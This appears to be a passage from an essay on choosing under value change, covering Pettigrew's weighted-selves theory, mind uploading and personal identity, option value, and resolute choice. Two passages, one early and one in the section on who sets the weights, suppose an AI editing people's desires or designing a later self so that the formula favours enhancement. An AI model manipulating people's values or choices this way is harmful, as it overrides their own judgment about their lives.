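Pettigrew thinks this rule makes it far too easy to give up one's values. He describes Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity a little more than deciding things for herself, and the conservation job fits those values fairly well. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity much more, and the job will fit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job fits her current ones. Under this rule she has to join the police, however small the gain and however much she changes. It is hard to see how she valued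 making her own decisions if she would give that up for so little.

An AI that could edit desires would make this problem worse, because the easiest way to give people lives they value is to change their desires until they value the lives they already have. The clinic did this when it removed a man's desire for company, and the same method would work on an electorate as well as on one person.

Later endorsement, the approval of a choice by the person who exists after it, can also mislead in ordinary cases. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty, while if she waits three months there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will also love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. She can predict this, but it is a poor reason not to wait. In another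 example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think it bad and regret the effort. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will regret not having written a book that met them. She can't use later endorsement to decide, because she will regret either choice.

### A single correct standard

If some values are correct, the woman could ask which of her two selves is nearer the truth. In Pettigrew's version of this idea, people's utilities are their best estimates of how good things really are. Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the true value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she rates it at 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 percent confident of one answer or the other, which would make her estimate either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these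 are equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her present rating. Her present estimate already allows for everything she expects to learn, so her present and later values don't conflict.

On this view, the woman should ask why her rating of the enhanced life would rise from 4 to 15. Mathematics might be wonderful in a way she is now too slow to see. The enhanced woman would then be like a better-informed adviser, and the woman should raise her own estimate now. But if the procedure would only make her like mathematics more, as a drug might, the 15 is no evidence that the enhanced life would be better. Asking why the rating would rise seems useful even for someone who doubts that there is one correct standard.

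Pettigrew doubts that objective values can settle every choice. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since almost everyone agrees that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But settling every choice would require one correct utility function that fixed exactly how much better or worse a life among books is than a life spent in nature, which he finds extremely implausible. Blackford doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about. He discusses the writer Ted Chu, who thinks human happiness matters only as a means to a cosmic purpose, creating intelligent non-biological beings who would carry evolution forward. Blackford can't see what would oblige us to adopt a goal that serves none of the values we already have.

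A less complete standard might still be useful. It could rule out an edit that removed a person's compassion, even if it didn't rank every pair of decent lives. But it might not help the woman, because she is choosing between two decent lives.

### Combining the selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to give weight to both present and later values. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that his current self makes decisions on behalf of this group for now, and will later hand that power to the next self. Each self has its own utilities. When the current self decides, it should use a weighted average of them:

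V(option) = Σ P(state, if she takes the option) × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, each of which includes what happens to the person and what she values at each time. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that her successive selves in a state assign to that state. The weights α₁ to αₙ are zero or more, add up to 1, and can differ between states. P is her present credence, or degree of belief, that the state will come about if she takes the option. She should choose the option with the highest V.

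The formula uses only her present credences because all her selves want true beliefs, and her present credences are her best attempt at them, given everything she knows about her past and possible future beliefs. A friend making a decision for a group can fairly rely on his own well-informed beliefs, but the group could complain if he used only his own values. Pettigrew thinks her later selves would have the same complaint if she used only her present values.

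Pettigrew averages utilities instead of combining preferences because a ranking leaves out how strongly each self prefers one thing to another. The present woman ranks staying first and the later one ranks enhancement first, so their rankings alone leave a tie. Adding more selves would not remove the problem. He compares two groups of three people choosing between options *a* and *b*. In each group, two people prefer *a* and one prefers *b*. In the first group, the utilities are 10, 4 and 7 for *a* and 1, 5 and 3 for *b*, so *a* has the higher average, 7 to 3. In the second, they are 5, 1 and 6 for *a* and 4, 10 and 4 for *b*, so *b* has the higher average, 6 to 4. A method that uses only rankings could not tell the groups apart.

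The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions that he considered reasonable: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; no one person always decides the result; and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Pettigrew would give up the last condition, because where people rank the other options can indicate how strongly they feel about these two. Measuring that strength directly would be better, and he thinks we can.

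Pettigrew objects to the seemingly simpler method of letting each self work out its own expected utilities and then averaging those, because people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. For example, Maura and Noni are considering a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 percent sure that it is the film she would like. Going therefore has an expected utility of 1 for each, compared with 0 for staying at home, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, the average of their utilities from going will be −1.

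The same example, which Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Matthias Hild, exposes a weakness in Pettigrew's own approach. The verdict depends on how finely the two women describe the possible outcomes. If they describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", they both rate it at 1 and should go. If they distinguish the two films and average their utilities for each, they should stay at home. Pettigrew admits this weakness but believes he can deal with it.

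His argument for a weighted average over other ways of combining utilities is that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it has to be. Suppose three friends rate an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group rating of 1 would be a bad compromise, because 4 is closer to all three ratings.

### The worked example

We give the woman's later self a weight of *w* and her present self a weight of 1 − *w*. Staying is worth 10 to both, so it scores 10 whatever the weights. Enhancement scores 4(1 − *w*) + 15*w*, or 4 + 11*w*.

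| Option | Present self | Later self | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enhancement | 4 | 15 | 4 + 11*w* |
| Enhancement, with the later self's utilities rescaled | 4 | 9 | 4 + 5*w* |

She should accept if 4 + 11*w* is more than 10, that is, if *w* is more than 6/11, or about 0.55. With equal weights, enhancement scores 9.5, just below 10, so she should refuse. Suppose we also count a past self, who shared her present values and worked for years to build the life she has. If all three selves have equal weight, enhancement's score drops to about 7.7.

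The later self in the first row is the unenhanced woman in her fifties. An enhanced self might rate her old life at only 1, but that self will never exist if the woman stays unenhanced. Pettigrew's formula therefore leaves that rating out, because it averages only the ratings of selves who exist in a given state.

The last row of the table is more troubling. Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we can multiply all the enhanced woman's utilities by 0.6, or subtract 6 from all of them, and still describe the same preferences. Either change turns her 15 into a 9. Enhancement then scores 4 + 5*w*, which is at most 9, and it loses even if the later self has all the weight.

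When the same people exist whatever we choose, shifting the zero point of one person's utility scale makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every option. Here the enhanced woman exists only if the offer goes ahead. Subtracting 6 from her utilities therefore lowers the value of enhancement but not the value of staying as she is. To reach any verdict, the woman needs to know that her later self's 15 and her present self's 10 are on the same scale.

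### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Economists have long faced the problem of comparing how good outcomes are for different people, and R. A. Briggs raised it in 2015 for different selves of one person. A simple proposal gives everyone's worst possible outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. But then a person lowers the score of her current life whenever she imagines a new best one. An enhanced woman could probably imagine far better lives than we can, so this rule would make her ordinary pleasures count for less, even if she enjoyed them as much as ever.

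Another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, is that one person could put herself in the place of others and judge, for example, whether it is better to be Ben in one situation or Camille in another. If the woman could do this for her two selves, she would have a common scale. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such preferences make better sense than critics suppose, but that they still don't offer a promising solution. Pettigrew worries that we most need such comparisons when our values will change a great deal, which is also when it is hardest to imagine having the new ones.

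Finding something that both selves value equally might help us compare their utilities. Aneri's liking for chocolate ice cream doesn't provide this, even if it hasn't changed since she joined the police, because utilities apply to whole outcomes. Eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is worth more to her than it was, because being a police officer is worth more to her. She can say only that the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. This gives her two scales the same unit but not the same zero, and the woman's example shows that the zero matters.

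Pettigrew therefore suggests matching intervals. The woman can compare how much her regard for the enhanced life would grow with the gap between two outcomes on her present scale. She now rates the enhanced life at 4, her present life at 10, and a life without her closest friends at −1. If the growth is as large as the gap between the last two, which is 11, her later rating of the enhanced life is 4 + 11 = 15. If it matches only the gap between her present life and one without the garden, which she rates at 5, her later rating is 4 + 5 = 9. A second match, for another outcome, would fix both the zero and the unit of her later scale.

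On this method, enhancement can win at some weight only if her regard for it would grow by more than 6, the amount by which she now prefers to stay. She can understand the question of whether it would grow that much, but answering it is harder. She can't consult the enhanced woman beforehand, and an enhancement that changed how she remembered loving her garden would make the later comparison unreliable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions research on how disabled people judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are difficult. Someone who rates her life higher than before may have a better life, or she may be using the numbers differently.

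The method also assumes that we can measure each self's utilities. Pettigrew measures them by the gambles a person would accept. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Climbers wouldn't value a safe mountain in the same way. If someone values a change partly because she might lose herself in it, we can't find its value by comparing a guaranteed version with a gamble, because the guarantee removes part of what she values.

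Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), which Pettigrew considers the closest to his own work, concerns someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. Bykvist argues that it doesn't matter how you would have felt about a life you never lead. Briggs similarly gives priority to the preferences a person actually comes to have over those she would have had otherwise, without favoring her present ones. Both would ignore the enhanced woman's low opinion of a life she never went back to. But they still have to compare selves, because someone who would regret marriage a little and single life a lot needs a common scale to know which regret is greater.

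### Whether a later self is someone else, and who sets the weights

Paul objects that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. Fairness requires people who share a house to consider what the others want, but the woman expects to live her life at fifty herself, not to share it with someone else. Pettigrew could reply that his method only requires her values to conflict over time, whether or not her selves are separate people. We already expect young people to save for an old age in which their tastes will be different.

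That reply works well for pensions but less well for radical changes. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if it does. He would surely object to giving the future landowner a say in his decisions. If he prevents the landowner from ever existing, the landowner can't complain of being left out, and neither can the enhanced woman if she never exists.

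Averaging also gives a lot of power to whoever designs the later self. Suppose the AI could produce an enhanced woman who rated her life at 1,000 on a properly matched scale. The formula would favor enhancement if her later self had a weight of just over 0.006. So even if the woman gave very little weight to her future values, an AI trying to get her to accept could make the formula recommend enhancement by making her later self love the result more intensely.

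If the intensity is fixed, the answer depends on the weights. Susanne Burri points out in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) that, on Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew does suggest that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble us, for example in their memories and values, and some weight to past selves if we are benefiting from their sacrifices. Under the first suggestion, a more radical change gives the later self less weight. If the woman's later self had a weight of 0.3, that self would have to rate the enhanced life above 24 for it to win.

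Burri tests the idea on Fernando, who can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should follow his present values and make the promise. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits. But her later values seem morally better, and Burri thinks it reasonable to give them more weight because of this. Pettigrew's theory can allow this weighting, but it can also allow almost any other.

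The woman must therefore choose *w* herself, using the values she has now. If she thinks her attachment to her family matters more than anything an enhanced mind could enjoy, she will give her later self a weight below 6/11 and refuse. Her enhanced self would probably have chosen a higher weight. She could take that into account, but she would first have to decide how much it should count.

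## Whether you would survive uploading

Giving weight to a later self's values makes sense only if that later self will be you. The forty-year-old woman would presumably survive an enhancement that left her brain in place, but she guessed that her chance of surviving an upload was 50 percent.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person who was uploaded. The upload might have no experiences at all, or it might be conscious and remember that person's life but still be someone else.

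The method affects both questions. Destructive uploading leaves nothing of the old brain, so if the upload isn't her, she is dead. Gradual replacement has no obvious moment when she could have died or lost consciousness, so it is easier to believe she survives. Non-destructive uploading, which would scan a brain without harming it, makes it harder to believe that the upload is her, because she would still be sitting in the clinic when it woke up.

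### Whether an upload would be conscious

Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He points out that although nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either.

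In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a brain piece by piece with silicon parts, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the original did. He assumes that this is possible. The patient talks and behaves just as before, but her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished when the surgeons replaced one part, they could divide that replacement into ten smaller steps, and keep dividing any step at which it still vanished. Eventually, either it would fade over several steps, or replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, would end it. The second seems very unlikely. If it faded, there might be a stage at which she saw only in black and white while sincerely praising the colors of a sunset. Chalmers doubts that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that she would remain fully conscious.

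Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, takes fading more seriously. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. That patient probably knows about the assistant, but someone with silicon parts in her brain might not know she was relying on them. Since she could still do everything she used to do, she would have no way to notice that her mind was shrinking. As a test, surgeons could replace only the tissue that does arithmetic and ask her whether multiplying 5 by 5 still felt the same. She might say yes even if the implant did no thinking, because the answer would still reach the conscious part of her mind.

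Asking people who had already uploaded wouldn't help, because an exact imitation of a conscious person would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends and relatives have silicon parts and seem normal. He is probably right, but they would be just as convinced if functionalism were false, and a whole society of uploads could then be unconscious without anyone knowing.

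The argument from fading is better evidence than that, but it applies only to replacement parts that do exactly what the neurons did. Agar notes that some of the brain's fastest work, such as calculating the path of a tennis ball, is unconscious, and he wonders whether thinking could be too fast to be conscious. If so, an upload that ran a million times faster than a brain would be riskier than one that ran at the same speed.

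### The gradual argument for survival

Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. A twin who matched the woman molecule for molecule would be conscious in just the way she is, but if someone killed her and spared the twin, she would be dead. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months:

1. After each operation, Dave is the same person he was the month before.
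2. If that is true every month, the person at the end is the person who started.
3. So Dave survives with a brain made entirely of silicon.

The second step is hard to deny, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first step must say that Dave dies in some particular month. Since the surgeons could replace fewer neurons at a time, anyone who denies the first step must eventually say that replacing one neuron can kill him.

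One reply is that, by the same reasoning, a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave survives a little less after each operation. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and we don't think this is slowly killing us. That won't persuade someone who thinks a person is a living brain, since ordinary turnover keeps the brain alive and Dave's operations get rid of it.

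Chalmers then imagines the replacement happening faster. If Dave can survive it over several years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours or minutes, or all at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the stages in between are essential to survival. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one at a time still have the same ship, but if they burn it and build a copy, they have a new one. He isn't sure how far the comparison applies to people.

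### The duplication argument against it

Suppose a clinic scans Dave's brain without harming him and creates an upload from the scan. The man who walks out still has Dave's friends and owns Dave's house, so the upload seems to be only a copy. The upload would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed his brain, so if it isn't Dave in the first case, it is unclear why it would be Dave in the second.

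In a book excerpt published by Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and signs up to have his mind moved into an android. After the scan, he is horrified to find that he is still in his old body and still has the tumor, while the android has none. Schneider concludes that having Jake's mental pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake, because both of them have it. If a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, the real Jake is the man with the tumor. She thinks this requirement would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. Her claim seems too strong, since silicon parts that took over from the brain inside a person's skull would follow such a path.

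An optimist could say that the upload is Dave only when nobody else has a better claim. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to someone else. If the clinic's staff forgot to destroy the scanned brain, the upload would not be Dave, although nothing about it had changed. Saying that both are Dave is no better, because they would then have to be a single person, even if one was asleep while the other was at work.

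Chalmers prefers to say that Dave splits and survives as both, without being identical to either. He is reasonably confident people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to think they would survive destructive uploading too, but would hesitate to try it.

### Parfit on what matters

The idea of surviving as two people comes from Derek Parfit. *The Unimportance of Identity* starts from the fact that people have survived strokes that disabled half their brain. If surgeons destroyed half of Parfit's brain and transplanted the other half into a body just like his, he would survive. If they instead transplanted both halves, each into a different body, two people would wake up. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other, so neither is him. Yet his relation to each is the same as it was when only one half survived,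 and that relation was good enough. Parfit concludes that what matters is mostly psychological continuity, the persistence of a person's memories, intentions and character over time, rather than identity.

Parfit also has an answer to the example of the ship. Suppose all his brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They could do this in a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of the brain each time, or they could remove all the old cells before inserting any replicas. On a common view, he survives the first procedure and dies in the second. But the same new cells end up in the same places, and Parfit can't believe that the order of removing and inserting them matters so much.

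Parfit's surgeons use living cells, so extending this to uploads takes a further step. He also insists that whether a creature is in pain is a real question, however we describe the creature. So he could advise the woman to stop worrying about whether the upload would be her, but she would still need to know whether it would feel anything.

His view is also less comforting than it sounds. He admits that he wouldn't look forward to his replica's life, but he suspects that we have no good reason to look forward to our own futures in that way either. Someone who accepted this might find uploading more appealing partly because they had come to value ordinary survival less.

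### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young socialist who asks his wife to regard him as gone if he loses his ideals. He signs a document that will automatically give the land he inherits to the peasants, and that he can revoke only with her consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that her present husband can't release her from the promise because she didn't make it to him.

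Parfit contrasts the landowner with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later begging because craving clouds the smoker's judgment. The landowner's judgment is clear, but his values have changed.

Parfit explains the wife's attitude by distinguishing two relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an earlier day or still having an intention formed then. Continuity requires only a chain of such links, with each day connected to the day before. The landowner has the same body as the young man and is continuous with him, but they are only weakly connected.

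Chalmers thinks a person would probably survive an enhancement that completely redesigned her mind if engineers changed one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the last. The landowner would pass that test, but the young man would still say that he himself had ceased to exist. By the young man's standard, a faithful upload that still loved the woman's family and garden might preserve more of her than an edit that left her brain intact but removed those loves.

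But losing one's values is like dying only in some ways, as Parfit says. If the young man learned that the landowner would have terrible gout, he would presumably dread the pain as his own. The woman therefore has two things to protect, her future experiences and what she cares about, and she could lose either one while keeping the other.

### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether mind uploading, which it described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", is survival or death. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give the answers of 1,016 people: 27.46 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.23 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.80 percent gave other answers. (A few respondents endorsed both.)

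Philosophers were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 35.24 percent for survival and 40.06 percent for death. Doubts about digital consciousness may explain some of the difference, since only 39.19 percent were inclined to think some future AI systems would be conscious. Opinions also depend on what people think a person is. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 percent of those who held a psychological view of identity thought the teletransporter preserved the person, compared with 12 percent of those who held a biological view.

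With experts this divided, the woman would need a very good argument to be nearly certain either way. But she shouldn't simply adopt 27 percent as her chance of survival. A philosopher who leans towards answering "death" may still think survival quite likely, and the question didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks reasonable doubt is enough to make uploading irrational. He presents the choice as a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to move their minds into computers, and the philosopher John Searle, who argues that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them.

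| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is her | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | She lives, with biological enhancements, but misses the larger ones | She lives, with biological enhancements |
| She uploads and the clinic destroys her brain | She lives, with a far more powerful mind and no disease | She is dead, and a machine without a mind replaces her |

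Agar models this on Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The payoffs in Agar's table are all finite, so the probabilities matter. He thinks that even someone who is 80 percent sure that Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload. By the time uploading is possible, he expects medicine to offer very long and healthy lives, so she would have a great deal to lose. He also thinks she would value the extra benefits of uploading fairly little, because biological enhancements would satisfy most of the desires she has now.

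If we again count death as 0 and she has an 80 percent chance of surviving the upload, uploading has the higher expected utility only if the uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 times the life she would otherwise have. At those odds, Agar's conclusion depends on the gain being no more than a quarter, which the wager doesn't show.

| Situation | Value of refusing | Value of a successful upload | Expected value at *p* = 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Uploading wins above |
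|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, small gain | 50 | 60 | 12 | 30 | 48 | 83% |
| Healthy, larger gain | 50 | 90 | 18 | 45 | 72 | 56% |
| Healthy, with excellent biological enhancements | 80 | 90 | 18 | 45 | 72 | 89% |
| Healthy, enormous gain | 50 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 10% |
| A week to live | 5 | 90 | 18 | 45 | 72 | 6% |

At 80 percent, Agar is right about the first and third rows but wrong about the second, where biological enhancement is a poor substitute for uploading. He accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill but expects there to be few of them by the time it is possible. Even a dying person may have other options. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a car crash victim who must choose between an upload and a dangerous brain transplant. If the transplant has a 40 percent chance of giving the victim a life worth 50, its expected value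 is 20. An upload that would give the victim a life worth 90 is then the better choice only if the chance of surviving it is above about 22 percent.

The row with the enormous gain is a weaker objection to Agar than it looks. A large enough gain would justify uploading at almost any odds, but utilities represent the gambles a person would take. If the woman rates the uploaded life at 500, she would accept nearly a 90 percent chance of death to get it. Few healthy people would, however wonderful the life sounded. Agar similarly argues that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same.

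His table also leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but isn't her. She allowed for that when she first considered the offer, but she assumed the upload would be conscious. Suppose she now gives an 80 percent chance that it would be conscious, keeps the even odds that a conscious upload would be her, and ignores the risk that the procedure fails. Her own uploaded life is still worth 90, and refusing is worth 50. Uploading is then worth 36 if she cares nothing for a copy, 52 if she values a copy's life at 40, and 72 if she agrees with Parfit that a copy would have everything that matters.

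## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

So far the woman has had to accept or refuse at once, but she could also ask for time. If the offer stays open, she can decline today and still accept next year, but she can't undo accepting. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and they have a formula for it.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide later, when she will know how much each use is worth. Once she has developed it, she can't restore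 it. An analyst might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and compare the totals, as Fisher admits to having done himself. That makes leaving the land alone look worse than it is, because an owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out better. The correction is:

Option value = E[max(change, no change)] − max(E[change], E[no change])

Here E means the expected value and "max" means the larger of the two. The owner can expect E[max] if she learns the facts before choosing, and max[E] if she has to choose without them. Option value is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. It also doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

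Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later studied a firm that must decide whether to build a factory when the price of its product might rise or fall. They compared the chance to build later with a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy at a fixed price. Fisher shows that their option value is the same quantity as the environmental one. The right to postpone is valuable only if the firm learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. The argument therefore requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, as the OECD points out.

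Suppose the AI offers the woman radical enhancement, and she doesn't know whether she would still love her family afterwards. By her present values, staying as she is is worth 0, and enhancement is worth 100 if she would still love them and −100 if she wouldn't. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would. Accepting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so it is better than refusing forever.

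Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal the truth, but she would lose 5 by going without the benefits for that year. She would then accept only if the news was good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55. The option value, before subtracting the loss from the delay, is 60 − 20 = 40. If she loses 5 each year, she should be willing to wait almost eight years for a certain answer.

An irreversible choice can still be right for her. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning against ruling out all irreversible actions. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which we then weigh against the costs as usual. If the woman were more than 95 percent sure that the change would be good, waiting wouldn't be worth it even if she would know for certain next year.

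The same calculation applies if the clinic could undo the change but she would no longer want it undone. Judged by her present values, she would have lost the option just as surely.

### When someone has to go first

The land owner learns what she needs to know just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. If the woman can find out whether she would still love her family only by having the enhancement, then after a year of waiting she would know no more than she does now. Waiting would be worth 20 − 5 = 15, so she should accept at once.

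Fisher and Hanemann doubt that land is usually like this. The main uncertainty is often about what development would destroy, and biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest. Some of the woman's doubts are similar. Researchers could learn a lot about how often the procedure causes brain damage by studying animals and milder enhancements. If Paul is right, she couldn't learn from such research what her new life would be like. She should ask the AI which of her doubts further research is likely to settle, because only those give her a reason to wait for the research.

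Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the information. If a few wells are enough, nobody has to drill along the whole coast. Similarly, the woman could learn from other people who make the change first. Suppose their reports have an 80 percent chance of being right, whether the change would be good or bad for her. She would then hear good news in 56 cases out of 100, and it would be true in 48 of them and false in 8. If she accepts only on good news, waiting is worth 48 − 8 − 5 = 35.

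| What she learns in a year | Value of waiting | Value of accepting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 55 | 20 | Wait |
| Reports that are 80 percent reliable | 35 | 20 | Wait |
| Nothing, unless she makes the change | 15 | 20 | Accept now |

The reports don't have to be very good. Waiting is better as long as they are right more than 65 percent of the time.

But everyone else can make the same calculation. If they all wait for someone else to go first, there will be no reports, and each of them will lose 5 a year without learning anything. Someone who knew that nobody else would volunteer should go first, since 20 is more than 15. If the volunteers were unlike the woman, as Moss warns, their reports would also be less reliable for her.

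A bigger problem is that, like Paul's vampires, the people who report back have already changed their values. Suppose everyone who still loves their family after the enhancement calls it a success. Of those who have stopped loving their families, some will say it went badly, but others will no longer mind and will also call it a success. If half of those who stopped call it a success, waiting is worth 60 − 20 − 5 = 35, so the woman still gains by listening. If nine in ten do, waiting is worth only 19, slightly less than accepting now. If all of them do, every report is favorable and she learns nothing.

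In this example a complaint is much better evidence than praise, because only people for whom the change went badly complain. The woman can also learn more by asking enhanced people how often they saw their children last month than by asking whether they are glad they did it, which invites an answer based on their new values. The children can check the answer about visits, and if they haven't been enhanced themselves, they may be the best witnesses she can find.

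### One small step at a time

The woman might hope to avoid the problem by changing gradually and stopping when she no longer likes the results. This works well if she can undo each step. If she can't, she could end up changed in a way she would never have agreed to, even though she was happy with every step.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account (*Dynamic Choice*, 2007), the device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can try every setting and then choose whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Taking the money seems sensible every week, but if he always does, he will end up with $10 million and in excruciating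 pain, and he would rather have stayed at 0.

The man's preferences are intransitive because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. As Quinn says, "most of us are like him in one way or another." One more bite of cake won't make anyone fatter, but many bites will. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also thinks we often face situations in which each act does almost no harm but the total harm is large.

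The self-torturer's values never change, and if he reaches the top, he will know that he made a terrible mistake. Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a chooser whose values do change. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity, and a Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, so he accepts. He can then take more pills on the same terms.

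Suppose Gandhi thinks five pills would be safe but more would be too many. The Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 percent of his original pacifism. He is comfortable losing another five points, so he takes five more pills, and the Gandhi at 90 percent reasons the same way. By the end he is a murderer and, unlike the self-torturer, has no regrets.

The same could happen to the woman if each small enhancement left her caring slightly less about her family. She could stop after any of them, but each time she would have a little less reason to.

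### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A naive chooser makes whatever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will stick to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later selves will do and picks the best plan they would carry out. A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

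A naive Gandhi sincerely plans to take five pills, then makes a new plan at 95 percent, and so becomes a murderer.

A sophisticated Gandhi's choice depends on what he expects of his later selves. If he expects them to be naive, he refuses the first pill and gives up $5 million that he could have taken safely. If he expects them to be as farsighted as he is, he can work backwards from the end. A Gandhi with 5 percent of his pacifism left would take all the remaining pills. A Gandhi with 6 percent left would stop, because one more pill would lead him all the way to 0, a loss of six points. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 12 percent, at 18, and at every other multiple of 6 up to 96. The original Gandhi knows that he will stop at 96, so he can safely take four pills.

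Relying on this would be unwise. If each Gandhi would accept a loss of only four points, the stopping places would be multiples of 5. The original Gandhi would already be at one, so he should refuse the first pill. A small mistake about a later self can change the answer, and the woman knows far less about her later self than this Gandhi knows about his.

A resolute Gandhi takes five pills and stops because he said he would. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have all argued that sticking to a plan can be rational. Bratman thinks we should generally keep to a plan if there is no problem with it, and be wary of changing it in ways we will regret. Gauthier and McClennen think being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves our concerns, which sometimes means passing up the act that would serve them best at that moment.

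These arguments work well for the self-torturer. He can decide at the start to stop at, say, setting 20, and he knows he will regret it if he keeps giving in. They also help people torn between two options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham must either sacrifice his son or disobey God, and neither option is better than the other. He sets out for the mountain and then turns back at its foot. Each decision is defensible, but he would have done better to refuse at home, before he damaged his son's trust. Someone who abandoned a series of enhancements halfway could similarly lose her old life without gaining the new one.

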